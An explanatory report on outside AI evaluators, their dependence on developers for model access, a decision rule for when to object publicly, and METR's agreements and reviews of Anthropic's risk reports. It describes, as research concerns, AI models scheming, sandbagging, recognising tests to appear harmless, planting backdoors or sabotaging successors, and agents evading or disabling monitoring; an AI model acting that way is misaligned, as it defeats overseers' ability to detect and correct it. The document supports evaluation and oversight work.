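# AI evaluators' choice between objecting in public and keeping access to models

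## Why outside evaluators need developers' permission and what objecting can cost

AI evaluators are organisations that test artificial intelligence models, or check claims about their safety, from outside the companies that train them. METR measures how much demanding work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Governments also run evaluators, usually called safety institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI test their own models too. They have more staff for this and far more information, but they face commercial pressure to release models.

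*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes four types of test. Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Propensity tests check whether the model engages in deception or sabotage when it has the chance. Safeguard tests try to get past the refusals and filters meant to prevent misuse, and uplift studies measure how much a malicious person gains from the model's help. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn of 2026, while questions remained about the science and the field's independence.

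People question evaluators' independence partly because evaluators need pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. Only the developer can give that permission, and the developer can usually withdraw it. An evaluator that thinks a model is unsafe, or a safety claim is unsound, therefore has to weigh saying so against the risk of losing access to later models.

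### Why a closed model needs its developer's consent

A trained model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and the software that runs them. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and test the model without the developer's permission. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers and outsiders can use the model only through an interface the developer provides. Before release there is no public interface, so someone at the company has to set up the evaluator's account, connect it to the right version and, for many serious tests, relax the usual filters and limits on use.

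Outside evaluators can get access more easily after a model is released, and for some purposes that access is enough. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, accepts that a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only an application's inputs and outputs. Commenters to the agency thought that assessing the harm from malicious use of advanced models could require much more. Testing after release also comes too late to stop the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the commercial product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics.

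Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to their models, though an outside evaluator can seldom tell whether a security reason is a pretext. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, that rivals could profit from details of design and training, and that a version without safeguards could do damage if it leaked. They also mention a less respectable motive for keeping a model's exact version vague, which is that the developer could show evaluators one version and sell customers another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of the security risk with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire and document rooms on the company's premises. Hurel and colleagues, whose work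 Google supported, give more weight to the danger of theft, but they too find that security worries have made developers restrictive.

Evaluators also have no standard contract to appeal to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes individually negotiated agreements, with terms the public rarely sees, under which developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several proposed laws would give evaluators a right of access that developers could not withdraw at will, but at the start of December 2026 access still usually depended on the developer's consent.

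### What each level of access lets an evaluator find

Black-box access, the shallowest kind, lets an evaluator type in questions and read the answers. Before a release, this is enough to find some dangerous abilities and some ways around the safeguards, but it is a poor basis for concluding that there are none. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on how skilfully the testers ask. Charnock and colleagues also note that the method has proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model into different behaviour.

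Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and an outside evaluator can mistake a refusal for an inability. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks these safeguards, removes this large source of error and gives a better idea of the upper limit of what the system can do. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an evaluator with both versions can also compare them to measure how much the safeguards accomplish.

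Developers may also show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, the text in which current models work through a problem before they answer. The full text helps evaluators tell whether a model was unable to do a task or held back. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, attributes much of what researchers know about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, to reading this raw reasoning.

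Access to the weights and to the signals inside the network matters more as models learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model able both to deceive and to notice an evaluation could appear harmless in testing and behave differently in use. Evaluators cannot rule this out through questions and answers alone. With full, or white-box, access, they can retrain a copy to bring out suppressed behaviour, alter the internal signals while the model runs, or search for patterns that accompany lying. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered harmful capabilities that prompting had missed, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators should examine a model's internals to assess latent risks. A developer might also grant partial access by letting the evaluator use its own data to retrain the model through an interface, or by revealing the probability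 that the model gave to each word, so that fewer runs are needed for a reliable score.

Some questions are more about the company than the model, and to answer them an evaluator needs to read internal documents and talk to staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model miss risks that arise months earlier, when the developer is already using the model internally. By the time of those tests, a misaligned model might have started running outside the company's control or tampered with its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends on which uses the company monitors and how staff respond to alerts. In September 2026 several developers committed to giving outsiders access close to what their own researchers have. Such access usually goes to embedded evaluators, whose staff work in the developer's offices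 and on its systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

Short access periods also limit what outside evaluators can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that broke.

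### What a developer can withhold after a dispute

An evaluator that objects could lose anything on that list. Most directly, a developer could respond to an unwelcome report by leaving the evaluator out of its next release. It could also cut testing time from four weeks to five days, or offer only black-box access after previously showing the model's reasoning. Its engineers could stop answering messages. It could dispute which paragraphs of a report contain trade secrets, or refuse permission to publish at all, a power that developers held under the secrecy agreements METR signed in its early years. The developer doesn't need to announce any of these steps, and each has an innocent explanation, such as a changed release date or busy engineers.

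The contract gives developers some of these powers from the start. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes one such contract in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members who take part. Under a redaction right, it sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms are defensible as ordinary business protection, but OpenAI could use them just as effectively against a critic.

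Fear of losing access can influence evaluators even when no one threatens them. In a satirical story in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he fears that a cooler one would mean no further invitations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, over unflattering conclusions, and for funding that would continue whatever evaluators conclude. The letter is evidence that evaluators and their allies worry about retaliation, but it doesn't establish how often retaliation happens.

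Developers also have a reason to keep their critics, because they use outside results to persuade governments and customers that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, values external assessors for their fresh perspectives and their ability to validate safety claims. A company that drops a well-known critic loses some of that reassurance. A developer's reaction also depends on the finding. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about a model's capabilities may suit its developer, since they advertise the model's power. A finding that the safeguards fail, or that the company's safety argument does not hold, has no such commercial use, so it seems reasonable to expect developers to resent it more.

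### Four ways to object

An evaluator can object privately, to the developer alone. The objection sometimes goes to people well above the team that built the model. Transluce, for example, can take a disagreement to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The developer can then fix the fault without embarrassment, but it can also do nothing, and no one outside the two organizations will know it was warned.

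An evaluator dissents when it says publicly that a model, a safety claim or its own working conditions are unacceptable. The mildest form of dissent is a caveat in the published report, where the evaluator explains what it could not see and how far that weakens its conclusions, but leaves the verdict to readers. Transluce has said that it will list what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain the limits of its own pilot, and Apollo's paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that agreement as essential to the arrangement.

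An evaluator can publicly criticize a developer by stating a judgment, such as that the developer should not have released the model or that the evidence does not support the company's claim. Doing so risks the evaluator's access to models. An evaluator can also withdraw from the work, but it then loses access for certain, and readers may never learn that anything was wrong unless it explains why it left.

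### A rule for choosing

Suppose an evaluator has already told the developer about a problem and must decide whether to tell the public too. Let r be its confidence that the problem is real, and let D be how much more harm a public statement would prevent than telling only the developer, if the problem is real. The expected benefit of speaking publicly is then r × D.

Speaking also raises the chance that the evaluator loses its access. Let q be the increase. If the access goes, so does A, the harm that the evaluator could have helped to avert at later releases, along with c, the organisation's own losses in income, staff or legal costs. The evaluator should speak when

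r × D > q × (A + c)

or, put as a threshold, when its confidence r exceeds q × (A + c) / D. Only the added risk counts in q. An evaluator whose access was about to end anyway has little to lose by speaking.

An illustrative example shows how the parts interact; the numbers are inventions. Let H be the harm at stake in a release with a serious problem. The evaluator expects ten more releases from this developer, each with a 5% chance of such a problem. A public warning averts the harm 30% of the time and a quiet one 10% of the time. The organisation's own losses, c, are zero. Then

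D = (0.30 − 0.10) × H = 0.20H

A = 10 × 0.05 × 0.30 × H = 0.15H

If speaking adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing access (q = 0.5), the evaluator should speak once its confidence passes 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.20, or 37.5%. If the developer is more tolerant and q = 0.1, the threshold is 7.5%. Both figures are well below the near-certainty that a cautious organisation might want before criticising a company in public. They are also slightly too high, because the calculation of A assumes that the evaluator keeps its access through all ten releases, however many warnings it gives.

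The threshold rises if other developers also react to the criticism. Suppose that four of them, each with ten releases ahead, would react in the same way. A rises to 0.60H, and at q = 0.5 the threshold is 150%. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the evaluator never speaks, even when it knows that it is right. This can happen without any coordination between the companies, as long as each prefers an evaluator that has not embarrassed a competitor. Apollo Research has argued that outside evaluators do their best work on scheming when they pool expertise and spread it over several developers. On these numbers, working with several developers also gives evaluators more to lose from a single public statement. If the developers are more tolerant of criticism, so that q = 0.1, the threshold for four developers is only 30%.

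The rule can also rank forms of dissent. For a single developer, suppose that a published caveat averts the harm 15% of the time, only slightly more often than a quiet word, but adds just 5 percentage points to the risk of losing access. The confidence threshold for publishing the caveat is then 15%. The caveat is a better choice than public criticism at q = 0.5 up to 45% confidence, and criticism is better above that. Withdrawal makes the loss of access certain (q = 1) and raises the threshold to 75%, so it is a worse choice than public criticism unless leaving makes the warning more effective.

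Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, provides a limited check on the 30%. It covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, in which its researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of those findings (86%), they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had made public and attributed to the finding. The remaining 14% does not measure how often warnings work, because companies may have fixed some faults without saying so, and a documented response does not prove that it averted harm. If 14% were the true rate, and quiet warnings still worked 10% of the time, D would shrink to 0.04H and A to 0.07H, and the threshold at q = 0.5 would rise to 87.5%. Evaluators also need to know how much more they achieve in public than in private, which the study does not measure.

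### Access that an evaluator never uses for dissent

A common defence of silence is that the evaluator is saving its access for a more important case. The figure of 0.15H for future access, however, takes it for granted that the evaluator would go public when that case arrived. For an evaluator that would only ever object quietly, the right success rate is 10%, and

A = 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 × H = 0.05H

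An evaluator that has resolved never to object in public has a third as much to protect. At q = 0.5 its threshold for objecting is 12.5%, so by its own accounting it should object fairly readily. Saving access for later justifies silence now only if there is a later case in which the evaluator would speak.

The evaluator with four developers to lose is in the same position, though less obviously. Its 150% threshold assumed an A of 0.60H, which includes the benefit of future public warnings. If it reasons the same way at every release, it will never give those warnings, so its access is worth only 0.20H and the threshold drops to 50%.

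The argument would hold if evaluators knew how many releases were left, but nobody does. A shrinks with each release, and once six are left at each developer, the threshold has fallen to 90%, so an evaluator confident in its finding would object publicly. But an evaluator that always expects ten more releases never reaches that point. It would do better to write down in advance what kind of finding would make it go public, because if it can't think of one, it has no reason to save its access for a later objection.

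The best reply is that access has value beyond warnings and the quiet influence already counted in the 0.05H. In routine reports, an evaluator tells governments and other researchers what the newest models can do, whether or not anyone acts on a particular release. Apollo Research notes that a third party can also review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without exposing secrets. Let K be the value of this public knowledge. With one developer and q = 0.5, K would have to exceed 0.35H, seven times the value of the quiet influence, for permanent silence to be right even when the evaluator is certain of the problem. Someone who sees evaluation mainly as a public record of a fast-moving technology might think K is that large.

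K partly depends on an evaluator's willingness to dissent. Readers learn something about a model from an organisation's lack of objection only if that organisation would have been willing to object. When that willingness is in doubt, confirmations of a company's safety claims lose much of their value. Test scores remain more useful than verdicts, because readers can use a score without knowing what the evaluator would have been willing to say about it.

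### What the rule leaves out

False alarms cost nothing in the rule apart from the risk to access. In life they can delay a useful product, injure a company that did nothing wrong and make the next warning easier to dismiss. Leicht worries about this last effect. When evaluators publish dramatic results, and the model then ships and causes no visible damage, sceptics can say that the evaluators cried wolf and use the episode to discount later and better-founded alarms. It is easy enough to add the cost. If a false alarm does harm F, the evaluator should speak when

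r × D > q × (A + c) + (1 − r) × F

With F at 0.05H, the threshold in the first example moves from 37.5% to 50%.

An evaluator can also lose credibility by keeping quiet. Leicht argues that if results did point to serious present danger, evaluators should publicly press for a halt, partly to protect their own standing. If a disaster followed a bland report, the evaluator would find it hard to defend itself by saying it had raised the matter in private. Whether this risk outweighs the risk of raising a false alarm will depend on how well the evaluator can document what it found.

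The rule also counts an evaluator's lost access as a loss to the world, although the developer may simply bring in another evaluator. If the replacement is as skilled and as willing to speak out, most of A is preserved, and the original evaluator has less reason to stay silent than it thinks. If the developer picks someone more accommodating, the loss may be greater than A, because a weak review can reassure people who ought to be worried. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. An evaluator deciding whether to speak out has to guess which kind of replacement the developer would choose, and it is a poor judge of this because most organisations think they would be hard to replace. That belief raises its estimate of A and favours keeping quiet.

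## METR's agreements with developers up to May 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. In early 2023 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under agreements that left it almost no freedom to speak. By the spring of 2026 four developers were letting it test their internal models, so it had far more access to lose, but it could also publish conclusions that the developers could not edit.

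### The 2023 pilots

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but not the one it released. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out particular abilities). OpenAI admitted these limits in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its testing. The released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that both changes mattered for the risky abilities ARC was looking for. It wrote that nobody could judge those abilities reliably until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning.

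The secrecy agreements restricted METR further. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement METR issued by May 2024, says that it had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform a decision about release. METR published a report on the two models in March 2023, but under these terms it needed the companies' consent. If METR had thought GPT-4 dangerous and OpenAI had disagreed, it could have objected privately or broken its contract.

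METR asked people not to call this work auditing. It described the pilots as research collaborations or informal trials of what an audit might involve, and said they had not provided meaningful oversight. It worried that outsiders would find its involvement reassuring because they assumed it had an official role at the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. The 2023 terms would have required METR to stay silent even about a dangerous model.

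### Little access until late 2024

In 2024 a critic of the AI companies argued that METR had apparently received no special access to models since the first half of 2023, though many people who followed AI safety assumed it still saw new models before their release. Other evaluators had received little access. The only recent pre-release sharing the critic knew of was by Google DeepMind, which gave the UK institute minimal access to a model. A later correction added that outside groups had tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks and could turn off its safety filters.

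METR's record fits the criticism. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between the March 2023 report and an August 2024 report on GPT-4o, a gap of almost 17 months. However, the list would not include work that METR never published.

Practical problems also limited METR's work with the companies. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support. Someone involved in the collaboration recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, and that both organisations were growing so quickly that their points of contact kept changing. METR conceded that it didn't have the staff to evaluate every leading company's models thoroughly at short notice. It still thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, especially for work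 that needed little of METR's time, such as commenting on a company's testing plans.

METR had little access to protect at this point, and it was blunt about the pilots' shortcomings. But it was also talking to developers about becoming a formal third-party evaluator, and whether it expanded would depend partly on their willingness to give it access. The hope of gaining access can also make an evaluator careful about offending a company.

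### What OpenAI reviewed and METR removed in 2025

METR's work with developers increased after August 2024. By the end of 2025, METR had listed 13 reports on models, ten of them marked as partnerships with a developer. All ten covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Eight covered OpenAI's models, so a break with OpenAI alone would have ended most of this work. The other three of the 13 reports covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public.

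OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before it came out on August 7, 2025. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had redacted:

- details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist";
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning;
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1.

None of this, according to Sato, affected METR's conclusions or tone.

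METR used the checklist to ask OpenAI about things that could make its test results misleading, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. Readers of the public report could see METR's conclusion but not the exact assurances behind part of it. They also had an incomplete account of what METR had told OpenAI six days earlier. Sato's list narrows the range of what might be missing, and many confidential reviews disclose less. Sato also defended the review as reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as a robust, formal act of oversight, but that defence is weaker when readers treat the report as a safety assessment.

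METR disclosed these reviews in a "Note on independence" at the top of its reports. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team" had required review and approval of the post because the company had shared sensitive information. Lawyers might reasonably check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why that would require communications staff, who usually manage the company's public image.

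In the November report, METR also relied on statements from OpenAI. It judged that the model posed little additional risk, based on these statements, its own tests and the model's reasoning. OpenAI said, for example, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR summarised the statements in a table and noted that it had assumed they were true without verifying them. For its assumption about how far capabilities might advance in six months, METR wrote in the table only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR left out the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company that developed it, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with that company.

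A developer can also limit criticism by setting the scope of a review. In October 2025 METR published a review of the tests OpenAI had run before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and it gave METR guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety advisory group. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish this review too. But OpenAI disclosed which of its outside reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so the public could see where it disagreed with them on recommendations within the agreed scope.

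### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

On the day METR published its Codex-Max report, OpenAI disclosed some of its contract terms for evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's own agreement may have differed. Under one excerpt, a tester may use its work in research publications if the use is not commercial, it discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI reviews and approves the text in writing before publication.

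"Confidential information" includes any model that the public can't yet use, everything such a model produces, and whatever the tester creates or discovers by using it. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. If an evaluator tests a version of a model in July and OpenAI releases a later version in August, the evaluator needs permission to publish its July results both before and after the release, because the definition covers individual versions and snapshots, and the public never received the July one. This is a realistic case, since ARC tested only early versions of GPT-4.

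Another excerpt lifts the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. A model's "time horizon", as METR defines it, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half its attempts. METR's estimates of how long time horizons take to double range from four to seven months. At those rates, by the time the secrecy lapsed, the newest models could handle tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as the evaluated model could, and a warning about that model would mostly come too late to be useful.

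OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract language it published doesn't limit refusals to those two grounds. It also doesn't set a deadline for OpenAI's answer or provide for an outside party to settle factual disputes. The excerpts permit disclosures that a law or court requires, but they contain no general exception for an evaluator that believes the public is in danger.

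In practice, OpenAI has approved a good deal of its assessors' work for publication. It points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular published after OpenAI reviewed them. It also approved METR's posts with their notes on independence, which it could have tried to remove. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors and says payment never depends on their results. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. None of this shows how OpenAI would respond if an assessor argued in a report that it should not release a model.

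### METR's rules for its own staff

METR has added restrictions of its own. The confidentiality policy it described in February 2026 sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people know which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

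Under the policy, staff should not use non-public information when commenting on developers. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that one model outscored another on METR's tests. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping judgements, such as that a particular company has nothing close to some level of capability. This is because a casual comparison by someone who has seen unreleased models could reveal a competitor's secrets.

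The rules also prevent the people who know most about a developer's unreleased systems from using that knowledge when they criticise the company in their own names. Such criticism has to go through METR's official publications, which the developer often has a right to review. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to. If a developer quietly stopped sharing its models, an employee following this rule could not casually mention it, though METR could still announce it officially if its contract allowed.

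### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

In late 2025 METR set out a plan to assess whole companies at regular intervals. Its earlier reports had mostly dealt with one model around the time of its release. It would now examine the risk of losing control of AI at each company, then combine the results into a public report on the industry. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR carried out the assessment in February and March 2026 and published the report, which is more than 300 pages long, on May 19.

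The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used, monitored and controlled their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. A METR researcher spent some weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR said they "had no editorial control".

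For METR this was an improvement on the terms of 2025, when OpenAI had to approve an entire post. A company could now keep a fact out of the report, but it couldn't rewrite or block what METR concluded from that fact. The improvement did not extend to the rest of METR's work. In June 2026, a month after the report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had again required review and approval of the whole post.

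*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that urges Congress to require such assessments, reports that a company could leave the process without any public record that it had taken part. Each company could also redact its own appendix. The article treats these as limitations of voluntary cooperation and does not fault METR's design.

The option to leave silently makes it easier for a nervous company to join, because its lawyers can agree to an unfamiliar assessment knowing that a withdrawal won't make headlines. Without the option, METR might have had fewer participants, or none. But it also weakens one of the main pressures on a company to stay when it dislikes an evaluator's findings, which is that people would notice if it left. Readers also can't tell from the published report whether any company withdrew, since it would list four participants whether four joined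 and stayed or six joined and two left when the questions became uncomfortable.

METR's report on the four developers that stayed was critical enough that a developer wanting only praise would have had reason to leave. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusions that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, and that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but could be disabled or fooled.

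### Restraint without a threat

METR acknowledged in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced how it designed the exercise, how hard it contested redactions and which unflattering claims it left out. METR did not report any threats from the companies, and it did not believe that its conclusions were distorted.

METR's admission that it held back criticism is valuable because readers normally can't see this kind of restraint. When a developer removes a paragraph, there is at least a request and perhaps a gap on the page, but readers can't tell when an evaluator drops a critical sentence because it isn't worth an argument. An evaluator that wanted only to protect its reputation would have kept quiet about this. The admission also makes it hard to treat the absence of threats as proof of independence, since METR held back without being threatened.

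METR may well be right that its main conclusions survived. They were critical, and the companies could not edit them. Its *Progress Report* adds that broad access let METR estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. If METR had contested every redaction, it might have produced a more candid report on fewer companies and learned less about the industry as a whole. But an omission can leave the main conclusions unchanged and still deprive readers of useful information, such as evidence that one company was more careless than the others.

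Small omissions can also add up, which is easy to miss when an evaluator considers them one at a time. The invented figures from the rule for choosing put the value of future access to one developer at 0.15H, where H is the harm at stake in a release with a serious problem. Suppose that publishing a minor criticism would avert 0.01H and add 10 percentage points to the risk of losing access. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.15H, or 0.015H, so the evaluator drops the criticism even if it is certain of the facts. Ten such criticisms would together avert 0.10H. If each carries an independent 10% risk, the chance of losing access is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, and the expected loss is 0.098H. Publishing all ten is slightly better than dropping all ten, although each fails the test by itself, because the evaluator can lose the same access only once. If the company reacts to the report as a whole and the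 total risk is 50%, the expected loss falls to 0.075H and the case for publishing is stronger.

Nobody outside METR can tell whether its omissions were of this kind. Outsiders can read the incidents that came from public documents, follow METR's reasoning from the evidence it publishes, and use METR's released evaluation software to run their own tests once a model is on sale. They can't test the internal versions METR saw or confirm what the companies told METR about their own practices. The companies privately supplied some of the incidents in the report, so readers have to trust that the companies did not share only the milder ones.

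The most direct way to check METR's view of its own conclusions would be to compare the private reports with the public one and see what is missing from the public one. METR wrote all four private reports and each company received the one about itself, so METR is left to judge whether its own restraint mattered.

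## METR's criticism of Anthropic and its access afterwards

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic gave METR more access over that time, even as METR's criticism of the evidence grew sharper. But in every review METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The relationship is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic treats a critic of its reasoning, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat an evaluator that called a model too dangerous to release.

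### The first review, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for duties that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding backdoors in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

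METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also read sample data from tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. It interviewed key employees and sent an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. It asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, what had happened with a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

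METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed the report's conclusion but not all of its argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the claim vague about which tasks counted as complex, and added that a model might not need to write out a simple bad motive. Opus 4 could in theory act on such motives "instinctually" without Anthropic's tests making it obvious, though METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities. Anthropic also thought a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that the model might want to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

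An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR's private objections evidently improved the report, but they also gave readers a better impression of Anthropic's original reasoning than METR had.

METR judged the redactions reasonable. They were small, Anthropic marked each one in the text, and they covered matters such as how it trains its models and filters training data. But METR asked Anthropic to summarize one subject publicly, the differences in capability between successive models, and Anthropic added some details. METR considered the remaining redactions on that subject the only ones that mattered to its assessment.

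### Sharper criticism in March and May 2026

The second review covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though this time it had two major objections.

One criticism concerned the tests of whether Opus 4.6 was misaligned. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how far the model's ability to recognise tests affected the results. The company generated new scenarios for each run, but METR expected the model could still tell they were artificial. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more. Anthropic claimed the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment,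 and METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain".

METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities. METR wanted more predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and tests of how well a model can conceal its reasoning when researchers train it to.

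METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was reasonable to consider this evidence, but it did not exist before the release, so an evaluator asked to approve Opus 4.6 in advance would have had a weaker case for approval than METR had in March.

Anthropic's private answers sometimes resolved one of METR's doubts but raised another. For example, Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report.

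METR was still broadly satisfied with the redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of the five as protecting intellectual property, though one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. It had labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it had told METR privately.

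METR had also reviewed an earlier version of the report, dated February 11, and published both reviews. It recommended that readers use the February review, because that one described the report as Anthropic had originally sent it. This solved the problem with the 2025 review, because readers could now see what Anthropic had argued before it received METR's comments.

In May METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's work, its argument that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that conclusion but finds that the report does not adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it had also seen non-public material, some of it from the previous review. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions this time.

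In October 2025 METR thought the report's evidence was strong enough to support its conclusion. Seven months later it reached nearly the same verdict, agreeing with a conclusion that the report it was reviewing could not support. Readers therefore had to take much more of the verdict on trust.

### The review of October 20, 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. It also raised its risk rating from very low to low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity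 evaluations but said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

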